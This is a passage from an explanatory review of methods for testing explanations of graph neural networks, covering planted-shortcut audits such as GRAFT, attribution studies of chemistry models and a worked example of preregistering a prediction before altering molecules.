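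The probes are probably the better evidence here. Their accuracy never declined from one round to the next, even for Michel electrons, whose cluster became less compact. The vectors can therefore carry more information about a class while clustering less tightly. All the silhouette scores are close to zero, so the classes overlap heavily at every stage. Training separate networks with one, two or more rounds of message passing would directly test how far information needs to travel.

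Voetberg and colleagues learned which categories the network separates early and that it can do without some of its edges, but not why it mislabelled the track. They warn that an interpretation of one graph may not apply to others. Their larger goal for later work is to find out whether the network has learned physical laws from its training data.

### Planting a shortcut to see whether an audit finds it

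An audit looks for features that a network should not be using. Sahoo and Mishra (2026) designed *GRAFT* for this purpose. It ranks the input features that matter most for each class; in a citation network, input features are often words. GRAFT selects ten nodes per class whose internal vectors in the network differ as much as possible, computes integrated gradients for each node, and averages the absolute values. The auditor then checks the top features for any with no sensible connection to the class.

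To check whether this works, Sahoo and Mishra planted a shortcut. They added a feature that was present in 95% of the nodes of one class and 5% of all other nodes, trained a new network, and ran GRAFT on it. The planted feature ranked in the top three for its class in all 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and first in nine. On one dataset, they weakened the link until the feature was present in 60% of the class and 40% of the other nodes, and it still ranked in the top 20.

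This is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because the same researchers designed the method and planted the shortcuts. They concede that counting how often each feature occurs in a class would also have found the planted one. They reply that a high rank in GRAFT shows that the network relies on the feature, because GRAFT uses the network's gradients. But their procedure doesn't test this by changing the feature and checking whether the predictions change.

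A harder version of the test would keep the planted feature random during training and link it to the class only when running GRAFT. Counting would then rank the feature highly, but a faithful method should not, because the feature would not have helped the network predict the class during training.

*DEGREE* reports a simpler planted test, in which one randomly chosen node in each of half the MUTAG graphs had a special feature value and a GNN was trained to detect it. The DEGREE method located the node every time. Because the node was chosen at random, the graph's structure gave no clue to its position, although the unusual value would be easy to spot without an explainer.

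GRAFT's findings can also change between training runs. For a graph attention network on the citation dataset CiteSeer, the lists of the top 20 features from different runs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.11, or about four shared features. For a graph convolution network on Cora, the overlap was 0.90, or about 19 shared features. Each run used different starting weights and data, so the networks may rely on different words, and low overlap does not prove that GRAFT is wrong. Even so, an audit of one trained network may not apply to a retrained version.

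GRAFT can also pass its feature list to a language model, which writes a short rule describing the class. The prompt includes the class name, so the model could write a believable rule for "Reinforcement Learning" from the name alone. People rated the rules highly, but Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that they did not include controls such as rules written from shuffled features. If people had rated those rules just as highly, the ratings would not be evidence about the attributions.

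### Chemistry cases with a follow-up test

McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) moved from reading explanations to testing them in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*. They invented rules for which molecules bind to a protein, labelled real molecules by these rules, and trained two kinds of GNN on them. The networks classified new molecules almost perfectly. However, integrated gradients often gave high importance to atoms irrelevant to the rule, and for one rule the AUC for identifying the correct atoms was only 0.60, so either the explainer was wrong or the network had learned something other than the rule.

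The researchers made small changes to individual molecules around the suspicious atoms. One rule required a primary amine (NH₂), an ether and a phenyl ring. The model predicted a binding probability of 0.97 for a molecule with all three. After the change, the molecule still had all three, but the predicted probability fell to 0.20. The researchers found at least one such failure for every rule where the explanations matched poorly.

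These failures prove that the networks had not learned the rules. They are weaker evidence that the explanations were faithful, because the paper describes no comparison with equally small changes to atoms of low importance, which might have caused the same failures.

The researchers' most convincing case concerns ADRB2, a protein that some drugs target. They labelled molecules as binding if they contained a benzene ring joined by a two-carbon chain to a charged amine. The network classified new molecules perfectly, but the explanations consistently highlighted only the amine. This suggests that breaking the rest of the pattern would not affect the network's prediction. When they altered a molecule so that it no longer matched the pattern, its score fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

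That one molecule is better evidence of whether the network had learned the full rule than the perfect test score is, because a single clear counterexample refutes a general claim. It does not show how often the network makes such errors, which would require counting them across many molecules. The labels were also artificial, so the result concerns this network and its training data, not how real drugs bind to ADRB2.

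Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, found a related problem in models that describe molecules by the fragments they contain. These models are not GNNs, but the data are similar. Explanations often marked irrelevant fragments as important because those fragments tend to occur with the relevant ones. Correcting for these background correlations made the true rule easier to see. Adding inactive molecules with matching fragments to the data also reduced the number of relevant fragments that the explanations missed. A chemist who sees the same fragment in many explanations should check how often it occurs with other candidate fragments in the dataset.

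A laboratory experiment can test whether explanations are useful for discovery. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues used explanations of GNN predictions to identify groups of compounds with shared substructures. Of the 283 compounds they then tested, those that worked against *Staphylococcus aureus* were concentrated in these groups. Compounds from one group worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice. This confirms that the substructures are useful for finding antibiotics. It does not show that the network used them, because it could have recognised the same groups by other features.

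*Histopathology images-based deep learning prediction of prognosis in primary mucinous ovarian carcinoma* uses GNNExplainer to colour regions of a tissue slide by their contribution to a patient's predicted risk, and describes the resulting heatmap as transparent and interpretable. If a pathologist recognises aggressive tumour tissue in the bright regions, the map is plausible. Replacing those regions with tissue from low-risk patients would test whether the network depends on them. Whether the tissue predicts survival is a separate question, which could be tested by following patients over time.

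### Turning a reading into a test

A qualitative finding remains a hypothesis while its only support is the pictures that suggested it. It becomes stronger evidence than a fidelity score when someone uses it to correctly predict the effect of a realistic change in new cases. For molecules, McCloskey and colleagues warn, a realistic change must obey the laws of chemistry.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer sees a benzene ring marked in nearly all explanations of a network that predicts toxicity, and claims that the network relies on the ring. Many of these molecules also have an NO₂ group attached to the ring, so the explanations are consistent with at least three possibilities: the network uses the ring, the NO₂ group, or either one.

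Before running anything, the reviewer writes down a prediction that replacing the benzene ring with cyclohexane, a six-carbon ring with only single bonds, will lower the probability of "toxic" below 0.50 in at least 30 of 40 molecules. A colleague draws the 40 at random from molecules that contain both groups and that the reviewer has not seen. A chemist confirms that the altered molecules could exist, and the team checks that the training data include similar ones. The network's input must also record the type of each bond, because otherwise it would represent the two rings identically.

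The team makes three more changes. It replaces the NO₂ group with a carboxyl group of similar size and shape, replaces both the ring and the NO₂ group, and swaps an unrelated side chain as a control.

| Version of the molecule | Average probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| Benzene ring replaced | 0.86 |
| NO₂ group replaced | 0.84 |
| Both replaced | 0.25 |
| Unrelated side chain replaced | 0.88 |

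Replacing the ring brings only 3 of the 40 molecules below 0.50, so the reviewer's prediction fails. If the reviewer had not written down a threshold, they could have presented the drop in the average from 0.90 to 0.86 as confirmation, even though replacing the side chain also lowers the average, by half as much.

However, once the NO₂ group is gone, replacing the ring as well lowers the probability from 0.84 to 0.25. The results suggest that either group alone is enough for the network to predict "toxic". The team formed this explanation after seeing the numbers, so they need to write down a new prediction and test it on a fresh random sample. Molecules that naturally contain only one of the two groups would suit this test because the team would not need to alter them.
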